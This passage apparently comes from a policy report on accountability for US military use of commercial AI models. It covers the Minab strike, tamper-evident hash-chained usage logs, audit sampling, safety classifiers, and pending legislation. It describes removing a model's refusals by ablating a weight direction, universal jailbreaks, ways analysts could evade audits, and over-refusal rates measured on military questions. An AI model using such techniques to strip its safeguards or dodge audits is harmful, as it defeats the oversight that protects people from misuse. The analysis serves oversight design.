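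Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest that Palantir could have built the check that users had wrongly assumed was there, though they do not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

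The second and third accounts are compatible. People left a mistake in the database, Maven passed it on, and some users assumed the software had checked it. Other safeguards had also failed or weakened. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

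None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the school's file, or that a relaxed filter, a lower refusal rate or an "all lawful uses" term contributed to the strike. The reported failures were old data and misplaced trust, and a model with every public safeguard could have repeated the same outdated record.

#### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident that spring provides clearer evidence of an AI mistake. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the claim as an ordinary intelligence report.

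According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. They did not name the chatbot, so outsiders can't tell who supplied it or on what terms. Chatbots with ordinary safeguards also make things up, so looser safeguards are not an obvious explanation for the error.

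### The Pentagon's unfinished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation into the Minab strike in March, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon also held back a separate review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, on the grounds that the two inquiries could not run at the same time. A source told CNN that this review would not have determined who was at fault but could have served as evidence.

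More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has not answered publicly because the investigation is still open, although officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Amnesty International USA says the Senate Armed Services Committee has backed limits on Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

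In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. The US had that duty whether or not AI played a part in choosing the target.

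Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The Pentagon's investigators may have checked it for Minab, but as long as their findings stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the military has corrected the right mistake.

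### What Amodei did not know

In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's role in the Minab strike. He replied that Anthropic did not have access and "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still said the use had not violated the company's policies, because Anthropic's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

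The Next Web objects that if Amodei doesn't know how the military used Claude, he can't know whether it followed the principle. This is mostly right. Amodei may have relied on the fact that officers normally approve strikes, and no report suggests Maven launched the missiles by itself. That is a reasonable basis for an opinion, but Anthropic couldn't verify it.

The principle is also easy to satisfy, because an officer who approves a recommendation after a few seconds has still made the final decision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. An overseer would need to know how long the officer looked at the target, what information was available and how often officers reject Maven's suggestions, and Anthropic had none of this information.

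Anthropic therefore could not act as a forum in Bovens's sense, because it had no account of the military's conduct to judge. It also could not show that its product had played no part in the strike. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that more than 580 Google employees raised the same problem in April, when they told their chief executive that Google could not monitor its AI on isolated networks.

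A developer can see much more when it hosts the service. OpenAI could describe in detail how a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT to edit reports on covert operations against China's critics. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official treated it "like a diary". CyberScoop reports that the account's user had also tried to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister with ChatGPT. OpenAI knew more about this official's work than Anthropic knew about its own customer's. But OpenAI had no government contract at stake, and it might be less willing to publish such a report about the Pentagon.

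### The Israeli military's use of commercial models

Reports about Israel have relied more on leaked company data. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The military accessed these models through Microsoft's cloud.

The increase is strong evidence that the military came to rely on these services, but not of what it used them for. Translating an intercepted call and translating a supply manual can produce similar entries on a bill. Unit 8200 reportedly used phone calls stored with Microsoft to identify targets, but this use of Microsoft's storage does not show that a commercial model chose a target.

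### The Pentagon's usage counts

The Pentagon publishes similar figures about its own AI use. In May 2026 it announced that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its AI portal, in five months, writing "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps). CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) puts the number of prompts at 57 million. Warren complained that the department offered only the amount of use as evidence of success.

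The number of users can mislead even as a measure of adoption. DefenseScoop reported an earlier total of 1.1 million "unique users", a term that normally includes anyone who has tried the portal once. In June, Emil Michael described 1.5 million people as using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the May figures, which average about 44 prompts per person, or roughly two a week.

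The count is even less useful for judging conduct. A request to shorten a job description and a request to profile a journalist each add one to the total. The total would be the same whether the portal refused every improper request or none. The audits of the FBI's Section 702 searches were far more informative because they measured how often staff broke the rules. The Pentagon could publish a similar rate for a sample of prompts, since GenAI.mil keeps users' chat histories.

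Such a rate would still leave out the most serious uses. GenAI.mil began on unclassified networks, where typical tasks include writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress. The Pentagon used Claude on classified systems, mainly through Palantir, so these totals can't help explain what happened in Venezuela or Minab.

### Records that could settle these cases

The table lists the records that would answer the main open questions. None of them is public, and some may not exist.

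| Case | Open question | Record needed | Who could ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | What did Claude do, and did it break Anthropic's terms? | Prompts and answers held by the Pentagon or Palantir | The Pentagon's inspector general; the armed services and intelligence committees of Congress |
| Minab | Did any AI tool affect the choice of target, and how carefully did people check it? | Maven's history for the site, including the data entered, any model output and the time reviewers spent | The Pentagon's investigators and inspector general; the same committees |
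| Chinese ship | Which chatbot made the mistake, and what safeguards did it have? | The analyst's conversation and the chatbot's settings | The analyst's commanders; the inspector general; the same committees |
| Israel | What did the military ask the models to do, and did the answers lead to strikes? | Prompts, answers and the related target files | Israel's state comptroller and parliamentary committees |
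| GenAI.mil | How many requests broke the rules? | A random sample of stored prompts | The Pentagon's inspector general; the armed services committees |

The House Democrats who wrote about Maven could not compel an answer, because they were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena, whereas a committee majority can demand documents. Anthropic could ask Palantir or the Pentagon what Claude had done, but it could not require them to answer either.

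## What can be logged and checked on a classified network

Anthropic had to ask Palantir what the military had done with Claude because the model ran on another organization's machines. Where a model runs largely determines who keeps the usage log, who can change the filters, and whether the developer can see or stop a particular use.

### Four places to run a model

A developer knows most about how its model is used when customers use the developer's own service. Every request arrives on the developer's systems, so the developer can log it, update the filters and suspend an account.

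Many agencies instead use a government region of a commercial cloud, which is a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft sets aside for public bodies and their contractors. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced approval for OpenAI's GPT models to handle sensitive but unclassified government work there, with "zero operator access" (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Prompts are encrypted on their way to the model, and according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, nobody working for AWS, the customer or the model's developer can reach the data while the system handles it. This protects well against a dishonest employee, but it also prevents OpenAI's staff from checking whether an agency is profiling journalists.

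Cloud companies make some exceptions so that they can detect abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them, and checks them automatically. This is the European documentation, and the rules in US government regions may differ. Microsoft runs its own filters and monitoring on its Azure cloud and does not pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. Its employees can read flagged exchanges, but approved customers can have this review and the related storage turned off. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Agencies with secrets to protect have a strong reason to apply for this opt-out, so human review may be missing where it is most needed.

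How much a developer can see of its model's use on a commercial cloud depends at least partly on the terms it negotiates. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Amazon's cloud in June 2026, customers could use them only if they agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers, as the security research firm Securosis complained.

On a sealed classified network, the developer may see nothing of how its model is used, as with Claude Gov. Anthropic does not supervise the tests that the Pentagon runs before approving a new version, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. When the customer holds the weights, as at Los Alamos, the customer can also decide whether to keep a log.

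| Where the model runs | Who holds the log | Who can update the filters | Can the developer see a use? | Can the developer stop a use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, and the customer if it keeps its own copy | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Government region of a commercial cloud | The customer; the cloud company may keep flagged requests | Mainly the cloud company | Usually only if the customer shares its data | Usually only through the cloud company |
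| Sealed classified network, as with Claude Gov | The government or its contractor | The government, which must approve any new version | No | No |
| Customer's own machines, with the weights | The customer, if it keeps one | The customer | Only what the customer reveals | No |

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

No row fully fits OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, because it combines a classified network with cloud-only hosting, OpenAI's classifiers and OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon has not crossed the company's red lines.

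Cloud hosting supports the claim least. It keeps the model off drones, but it does not let OpenAI see what users ask. OpenAI may not own the cloud, either. In March 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI would sell its models to defence agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. If Amazon uses its zero-access design there too, OpenAI's staff could not read the prompts.

Classifiers are more promising, since they can check every request without a person reading it. But someone at OpenAI has to receive the results, and no one at Anthropic could see Claude Gov's risk scores. A classifier can also check only what passes through the model. If an analyst pastes in a journalist's location history, the classifier may detect that someone is building a profile, but it can't reliably determine whether the agency bought the records, whether the agency has legal authority, or whether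 the journalist is American.

Users may also get past the classifiers. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who said they could find universal jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards on almost any topic) for every AI system. OpenAI can update its classifiers in response, but the Pentagon could treat an unwelcome update as a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic's restrictions.

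Transformer accepts that OpenAI's cleared engineers arguably give the company a better view of how its models are used than Anthropic had. The engineers will see the projects they help with, but one who sets up a logistics tool at one command has no particular reason to see an analyst's requests at another.

A classifier that can block a request is a real safeguard, and Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov, so Dario Amodei went too far when he dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. But OpenAI also claims more than its evidence supports. To verify that nobody has crossed a line, OpenAI would have to know that its classifiers cover every request, that its staff receive the alerts, and that they can read enough of the record behind an alert to judge it.

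### What a useful log entry contains

If the developer can't see the traffic, oversight depends on the government's log. A record that says only that an analyst used the model at 14:10 is almost worthless to an auditor. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance on what to record, including who authorised an action, what data the system used and how secret it was, and whether the action complied with the organisation's rules. The system should write the entry when the event happens, because people who reconstruct a record later may forget details or tidy them up.

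*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also proposes recording approvals and waivers, along with their reasons and scope. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who had approved them. This information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads.

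An entry for the profile of the journalist might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it lets an auditor ask |
|---|---|---|
| User and authoriser | Analyst 4417; the section head gave approval | Who was responsible? |
| Time and sequence number | 3 March, 14:10; entry 5,000 | Is anything missing before or after? |
| Purpose and legal authority | Foreign intelligence, case 88 | Was this within the scope limit? |
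| Data and its classification | Location records from a broker; unclassified | Did the agency have the right to use them? |
| Model version and filter settings | Version 3; surveillance classifier off | Which safeguards applied? |
| Waiver | A named official switched the classifier off for 30 days | Who granted the exemption, and had it expired? |
| Request and answer | Full text, encrypted | Did the stated purpose match what the analyst asked? |

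The purpose field matters most, because the analyst states the purpose and can lie about it. An auditor who sees "foreign intelligence" entered as the purpose of a request for a reporter's political views has reason to investigate.

### Chaining the entries

An administrator who can write to the log can often delete entries from it. A common defence uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different records with the same fingerprint.

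In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers the entry itself, its sequence number and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *i* = SHA-256(hash of entry *i* − 1, *i*, contents of entry *i*)

If someone deletes entry 5,000, the journalist's profile, entry 5,001 still contains the missing entry's hash, so a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the break. If someone edits entry 5,000 instead, its contents will no longer match its hash.

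This does not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from deleting the entry, renumbering the later ones and recalculating their hashes to produce a new chain with no breaks. To catch this, the agency has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control. Suppose it sends the hash of entry 9,000 to an inspector general on Friday. If the administrator deletes an earlier entry and rebuilds the chain on Saturday, the new hash at entry 9,000 will not match the inspector general's copy.

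The inspector needs the full log to make this comparison, but the lodged hash is only 64 characters long and does not reveal what anyone asked. The agency should lodge hashes often, because an administrator can rewrite anything added since the last one. The analyst's friends in the computer department would have up to a week to remove the entry if hashes were lodged weekly, but at most an hour if they were lodged hourly.

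Keeping a hashed log takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per entry. At 50 microseconds each, 75 million entries a year would take about an hour. Agencies therefore can't easily cite expense as a reason not to keep one, although storing the full text of requests securely would cost more than hashing it. In 2,000 randomised trials, the software detected every entry that Nakrani had changed, moved, inserted or deleted. This result is expected mathematically, so the trials mainly show that the program works as designed.

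### What a chained log misses

A hash chain protects only what the system records. If the analyst runs a second copy of the model on a machine with no logging, the official log will still pass every test. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats completeness separately from tampering, and asks whether a log still captures everything when the system is busy. The FBI's untracked searches were a failure of completeness.

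The chain preserves false entries along with true ones. An entry may be false because two analysts share a password or because someone typed in a false case number. The log also can't record what happens after the answer leaves the system, for example if the analyst prints the profile and hands it to a colleague.

Auditors can catch some missing entries by comparing records from separate systems. If a database shows that an analyst downloaded the journalist's travel records, but the model's log shows no use that day, an auditor can ask what the analyst did with them. Auditors could also compare the number of logged requests with how hard the computers were working. These checks work only if different people run the systems, because one administrator could otherwise falsify both records. The US standards body NIST recommends separating duties in this way and protecting logs against unauthorised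 changes. Duties are hardest to separate when a single unit holds the model's weights, the data and the log.

### How many requests to check

Even with a complete log, auditors can't read all of the 75 million requests that a department-wide AI system might receive in a year. If a share *p* of them is improper, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The (1 − *p*) term is the chance that a single check finds a proper request. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* checks find proper requests, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one check finds an improper one.

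| Share of requests that is improper | Number in 75 million | Chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 75 | 0.3% | About 3 million |

Random checks can reveal widespread bad habits but are almost useless for detecting rare abuse. At a minute per request, three million checks would keep nearly 30 auditors busy full time for a year. If auditors check 3,000 requests and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is improper, but there could still be almost 75,000 improper requests a year.

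The formula holds only if auditors recognise every improper request they sample. If one request in 1,000 is improper and auditors miss half of those they sample, the chance of finding any falls from 95% to 78%. An analyst can make improper requests harder to recognise by splitting the journalist's profile into forty harmless-looking questions. Auditors should therefore sample whole days of a user's work, or whole cases, as well as single requests.

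Auditors are more likely to find rare abuse if they target their review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they search the log for requests that combine a named person with location or contact records. The search returns 75,000 requests, including 60 of the 75 improper ones in the log. Checking 3,000 of these at random gives a 91% chance of finding at least one improper request. A well-chosen category can typically improve detection by about this much. Auditors should still check some requests at random from the whole log, because analysts may learn which words trigger a review and avoid them.

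### Automated monitoring and usage summaries

A classifier can do the first sorting, but when abuse is rare, most of the requests it flags can be false alarms. If 75 of 75 million requests were improper, a classifier that catches 99% of improper requests and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones would catch about 74 and wrongly flag about 750,000. An auditor who checked 3,000 flagged requests at random would have a 26% chance of finding an improper one, compared with 0.3% if the 3,000 were drawn from all requests. The auditor would still need further clues to narrow the search.

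A monitor's accuracy depends on what it screens for. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that a set of classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Those classifiers screened for help with weapons of mass destruction. Whether a surveillance request is improper depends much more on who is making it and under what authority, so a monitor for such requests would probably be less accurate.

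Models that judge other models also make mistakes on military text. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* used a model to sort answers to military questions into categories such as full answers and refusals. The judge often marked a full answer as a refusal because the violent content triggered its own safety training. The researchers fixed this by first searching for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only the matches to the judge. Three judge models then agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but they could agree and still be wrong, and the researchers had not yet compared them with human ratings across the dataset.

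An agency could test its own monitor by planting improper requests in the traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. The inspector would have to choose the requests without telling the people who run the monitor.

Usage summaries give overseers a broader view with less intrusion. Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, remove personal details and group similar conversations, so staff can see what people use Claude for without reading their chats. In a test on artificial conversations, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A defence agency could use a similar system to tell a congressional committee that, for instance, 4% of requests concerned named individuals.

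Clio protects privacy partly by discarding groups that contain too few users. This is sensible for a public report, but it would also remove a single analyst profiling a single journalist from the results. A committee can use summaries to see where use is growing and which categories to audit, and the auditors would then have to read the original requests.

### The log as a target for spies

The most serious objection to keeping detailed logs is that they would be valuable to a foreign spy. A complete record of what intelligence analysts ask would reveal whom they are watching, what they suspect and what they don't know. If these records were kept in one place, a single thief or disloyal employee could take them all.

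One reply is that much of this material already exists. GenAI.mil stores users' chats, and keeping inspectors from reading an agency's records does not make them safer from hackers. An audit also does not require a central archive. Each agency could keep its log on its own network and store only the hashes outside, so a thief who broke into the inspector's office would get hashes that do not reveal what the records say.

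Encryption can limit the damage inside the agency. Ojewale and colleagues rely on encryption and access controls to keep logs confidential. An agency could also require two officials, one of them from the inspector general's office, to unlock the text of a request together. That would slow down a lone insider, but not a spy who had compromised both officials.

The agency can also destroy old text without breaking the chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, each entry's hash covers fingerprints of the request and answer instead of the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text, marks the entry as redacted and records the erasure as a new link in the chain. An auditor can still prove that the event took place and what the system decided, but nobody can recover the text. Someone who guessed a short request could confirm the guess against the remaining fingerprint, so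 a careful designer would mix a random number into the fingerprint and destroy that number along with the text.

Erasing logs makes theft less damaging but also limits how long inspectors have to read them. If an agency erases text after 90 days and inspectors visit once a year, they will find mostly empty entries. Inspectors should have a say in the retention period and the power to preserve the records of any case under investigation. The danger from spies justifies encrypting, dividing and eventually erasing logs, but it doesn't justify keeping none, because the agency needs the same records to catch a spy among its own analysts.

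### Testing the model itself

Inspectors can learn some things about a model by asking it their own questions, without reading any secret requests. The military refusal study used this method. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected models to refuse, so the results describe hard cases rather than everyday requests. Employees of EdgeRunner AI wrote the study, and the company makes military models, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much.

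Among the 31 public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. The share also depended on settings, with a fast version of xAI's Grok 4.1 answering 58.1% when it replied directly but only 16.6% when it reasoned first. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different. Still, a contract that requires "minimal refusal rates" means little unless it specifies the test questions and settings.

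The study also separated the model's refusals from blank replies, which probably came from filters outside the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the questions and returned nothing for another 12.8%. An inspector could use the same distinction to tell which safeguard an exemption had removed.

The researchers then made a military model refuse less often, without needing OpenAI's help. The model was built on gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, found the direction in which the two differed most on average, and adjusted the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity along that direction.

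| Version of the model | Military questions answered | Average change in military task scores | Harmful non-military prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely modified | 3.3% | −0.3% | 95 in 100 |
| Moderate change | 69.5% | −2.0% | 57 in 100 |
| Strong change | 93.1% | −14.3% | 10 in 100 |

A moderate change made the model far more willing to answer, with little loss of skill. Removing nearly all refusals did much more damage, and the researchers recommend training a military model from the start without the unwanted refusals. They also want to keep refusals that do not obstruct a mission. The last column shows that this method did not preserve those refusals, because the model also became much more willing to answer harmful prompts unrelated to the military. An agency that wanted only fewer refusals about weapons could end up with a model also more willing to help with stalking.

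Inspectors should test with two sets of questions, one of legitimate military requests and one of plainly illegal ones, and repeat the tests after every change. When the customer holds the weights, inspectors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. The log can help if each entry includes a hash of the weights, since even a small adjustment to the weights would change the hash.

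## What legislatures have enacted and proposed

Inspectors need authorization to test a model or read its log. A statute is a firmer basis for that authorization than a contract or an internal policy, because a defence secretary cannot waive a statute unless Congress allows it, and a supplier cannot negotiate its requirements away. Congress has passed several AI rules for the military, but the main ones do not require the Pentagon to report that a developer has loosened its safeguards.

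### The defence authorization act for 2026

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. Legislators treat it as one of the few must-pass bills, so they attach many other measures to it. The act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of LawAI review in *The NDAA*. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require new standards or reports to Congress.

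Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, with any secret details in an annex. Because this duty is in a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, even if the board waived the directive itself.

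Legislators learn from the notice that a weapon skipped its review, and why. But the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, and it gives them no power to block the weapon. The directive also may not cover a language model that only recommends targets, so the Pentagon could have every filter on such a model switched off without sending a notice.

Section 1533 covers many more systems, but on a slow schedule. A team led by the Pentagon's digital and AI office has until June 2027 to design a standard assessment for AI models, covering matters such as testing, security and ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028. Congress gets a briefing within 30 days of important milestones, so members can question the method long before they see any results. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a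 year, so the Pentagon may replace some of today's models before assessing them.

A system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a model that refuses fewer requests and is used by 40 intelligence analysts does not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The number of users is a poor guide to danger, because a model that helps a small team choose targets is more dangerous than a widely used chatbot that shortens job descriptions.

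Section 6602 requires the intelligence agencies to track their AI. Good tracking could help the intelligence committees learn which systems exist. But a record that an agency uses a certain model does not show that an analyst asked it to profile a journalist.

Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. At the end of June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had done so, though it may have done so privately, since the act does not require an announcement. Under section 1535, the committee's report is due by 31 January 2027 and must include guardrails to keep decisions in human hands and prevent misuse. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own.

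### Senator Gillibrand's bill

On 2 June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a much stricter bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would apply only to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or the CIA.

The bill's approval rules apply to "high-consequence" uses. These include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations that affect outside networks, autonomous weapons and analysis of people in the United States. The defence secretary can add other categories that carry a material risk of outcomes such as death or a serious breach of the law.

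#### Approval, logs and notice

Before the military uses such a system in a real operation, an official who ranks at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it in writing. The Pentagon must first test the system in realistic conditions, review its legality and document its known limitations. It must also name a person, or a chain of people, accountable for each use and able to stop it, which would reduce Bovens's problem of many hands.

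The bill would also require the riskiest military AI systems to have usage logs that can support "oversight, investigation, and after-action review". It does not specify what a log must contain, how long the Pentagon must keep it or who may read it.

The secretary must notify the armed services committees of both chambers at least 15 days before the first deployment. The notice must describe the system, its mission, its testing and its "key safeguards", and identify the accountable people. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary can instead send the notice within 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation.

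The notice requirement applies to the first deployment in each category of use, not to each model. Once the Pentagon has notified Congress about AI that recommends targets, it could apparently change suppliers, retrain the model to refuse less or switch off a filter without sending another notice. The committees would then learn of the change only if it came up at the annual briefing.

#### Incident reports from suppliers

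AI companies would have 72 hours to report thefts of model weights, foreign spying, compromised supply chains and tampering. They would have seven days to report serious new vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress could learn of a theft within about ten days of its discovery, much sooner than it learned of most of the surveillance failures described earlier.

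The companies would send their reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. Michael's rank also makes him eligible to approve high-consequence systems, and he has personally negotiated with suppliers. One official could therefore negotiate a deal, approve the system and receive the supplier's warnings about it.

#### Limits on analysing Americans

The bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to track Americans and permanent residents in the United States, map their contacts, give them risk scores or compile dossiers on them. The ban would cover querying and analysing data as well as collecting it, so the Pentagon could not argue that searching records it already holds is not surveillance. It would also protect individuals, so it would not matter whether a profile of one journalist counts as "mass" surveillance.

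The ban has exceptions for cyber defence, for people who consent, and for force protection or counterintelligence against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people, facilities or operations. Another exception allows activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented basis. The bill attaches this exception to the last banned activity it lists, selecting a person for investigation, but an agency could argue that it applies to all of them.

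The U.S. Senate text separately bars using AI on commercial, public or leaked data if the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections for Americans. An agency could usually claim a different primary purpose, so the broader ban on dossiers is more useful. But that ban would not protect a U.S. citizen working abroad as a journalist.

### Whether the bill covers the removal of safeguards

S. 4656 has no rule about agreements to remove safeguards. The closest provision requires suppliers to report incidents that include "unauthorized alteration" of safety filters. It does not cover a developer switching off a filter at the Pentagon's request, because that alteration is authorised.

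The same list includes "manipulation" of safety filters, and the D.C. Circuit read a similar word very broadly in Anthropic's case. But "manipulation" appears next to "poisoning" and "corruption", so a court might well decide it covers only hostile acts. In any case, it would be odd to treat a negotiated exemption as a security incident.

Congress might learn of an exemption from the description of "key safeguards" in a deployment notice, but readers would recognise it as an exemption only if they knew which safeguards the public version of the model has. The bill does not require the Pentagon to compare the two sets of safeguards. It also does not require a count of exemptions, whereas the Biden framework made departments publish a yearly count of waivers.

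The bill also gives the inspector general no new power to audit the logs and sets no schedule for inspections. It contains no penalty for a misleading notice or an illegal dossier.

### Rival proposals and the 2027 authorization act

The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 is looser because it leaves the defence secretary to write the reporting requirements. It might therefore cover an exemption that Gillibrand's categories miss, but only if the secretary chose to ask about exemptions.

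The proposals also differ on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's text would put the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, which would stop a secretary from dropping it but still allow autonomous weapons. Gillibrand would ban most of them, with exceptions for uses such as defending a ship from incoming missiles. The Pentagon could field others only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the authorisation would expire after three years. Gillibrand's requirement resembles O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve dangerous systems one at a time, but it would not apply to software that analyses people.

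The authorization act for 2027 could write some of these ideas into law, but it is caught up in unrelated disputes. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the act to a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

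In mid-October, the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act still had two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A month later, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass the act without new controls on AI chips. No agreed final text appears to have come out by early December.

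Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Gillibrand would then have to reintroduce S. 4656, but as a member of the majority she would have a better chance of getting a hearing.

### Senator Warren's letters

Senators can question the Pentagon without a new law. Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about AI contracts at least three times in 2026.

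Senator Elizabeth Warren's first letter concerned xAI's chatbot, Grok. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), published by her office, says she cited reports that an NSA review had found security problems with Grok that other models did not have. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had reportedly resigned after colleagues paid little attention to warnings about the chatbot. On 16 March, Warren asked for the xAI agreement, the messages exchanged about it and an account of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems. She gave the Pentagon until 30 March to answer.

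Warren wrote again on 23 March. In her letter of 6 July, she complained that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had revealed nothing about its contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

In her July letter, Warren asked ten questions and set a deadline of 20 July. She requested the full text of the agreements with the eight companies announced in May, and asked whether the Pentagon had given any of them narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked whether the Pentagon bought location data in bulk and used AI to analyse it, whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance, and how the Pentagon checked AI-generated targeting information. She wanted as much of the answer as possible to be unclassified.

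Most of these questions were well chosen, but one would have revealed little. Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as on 28 February. OpenAI had published new surveillance language on 2 March, so the Pentagon could have truthfully answered "no" without revealing whether that language was still in the terms. Warren also did not ask directly who keeps the usage logs or who may read them, although the full contracts would presumably include any terms on this.

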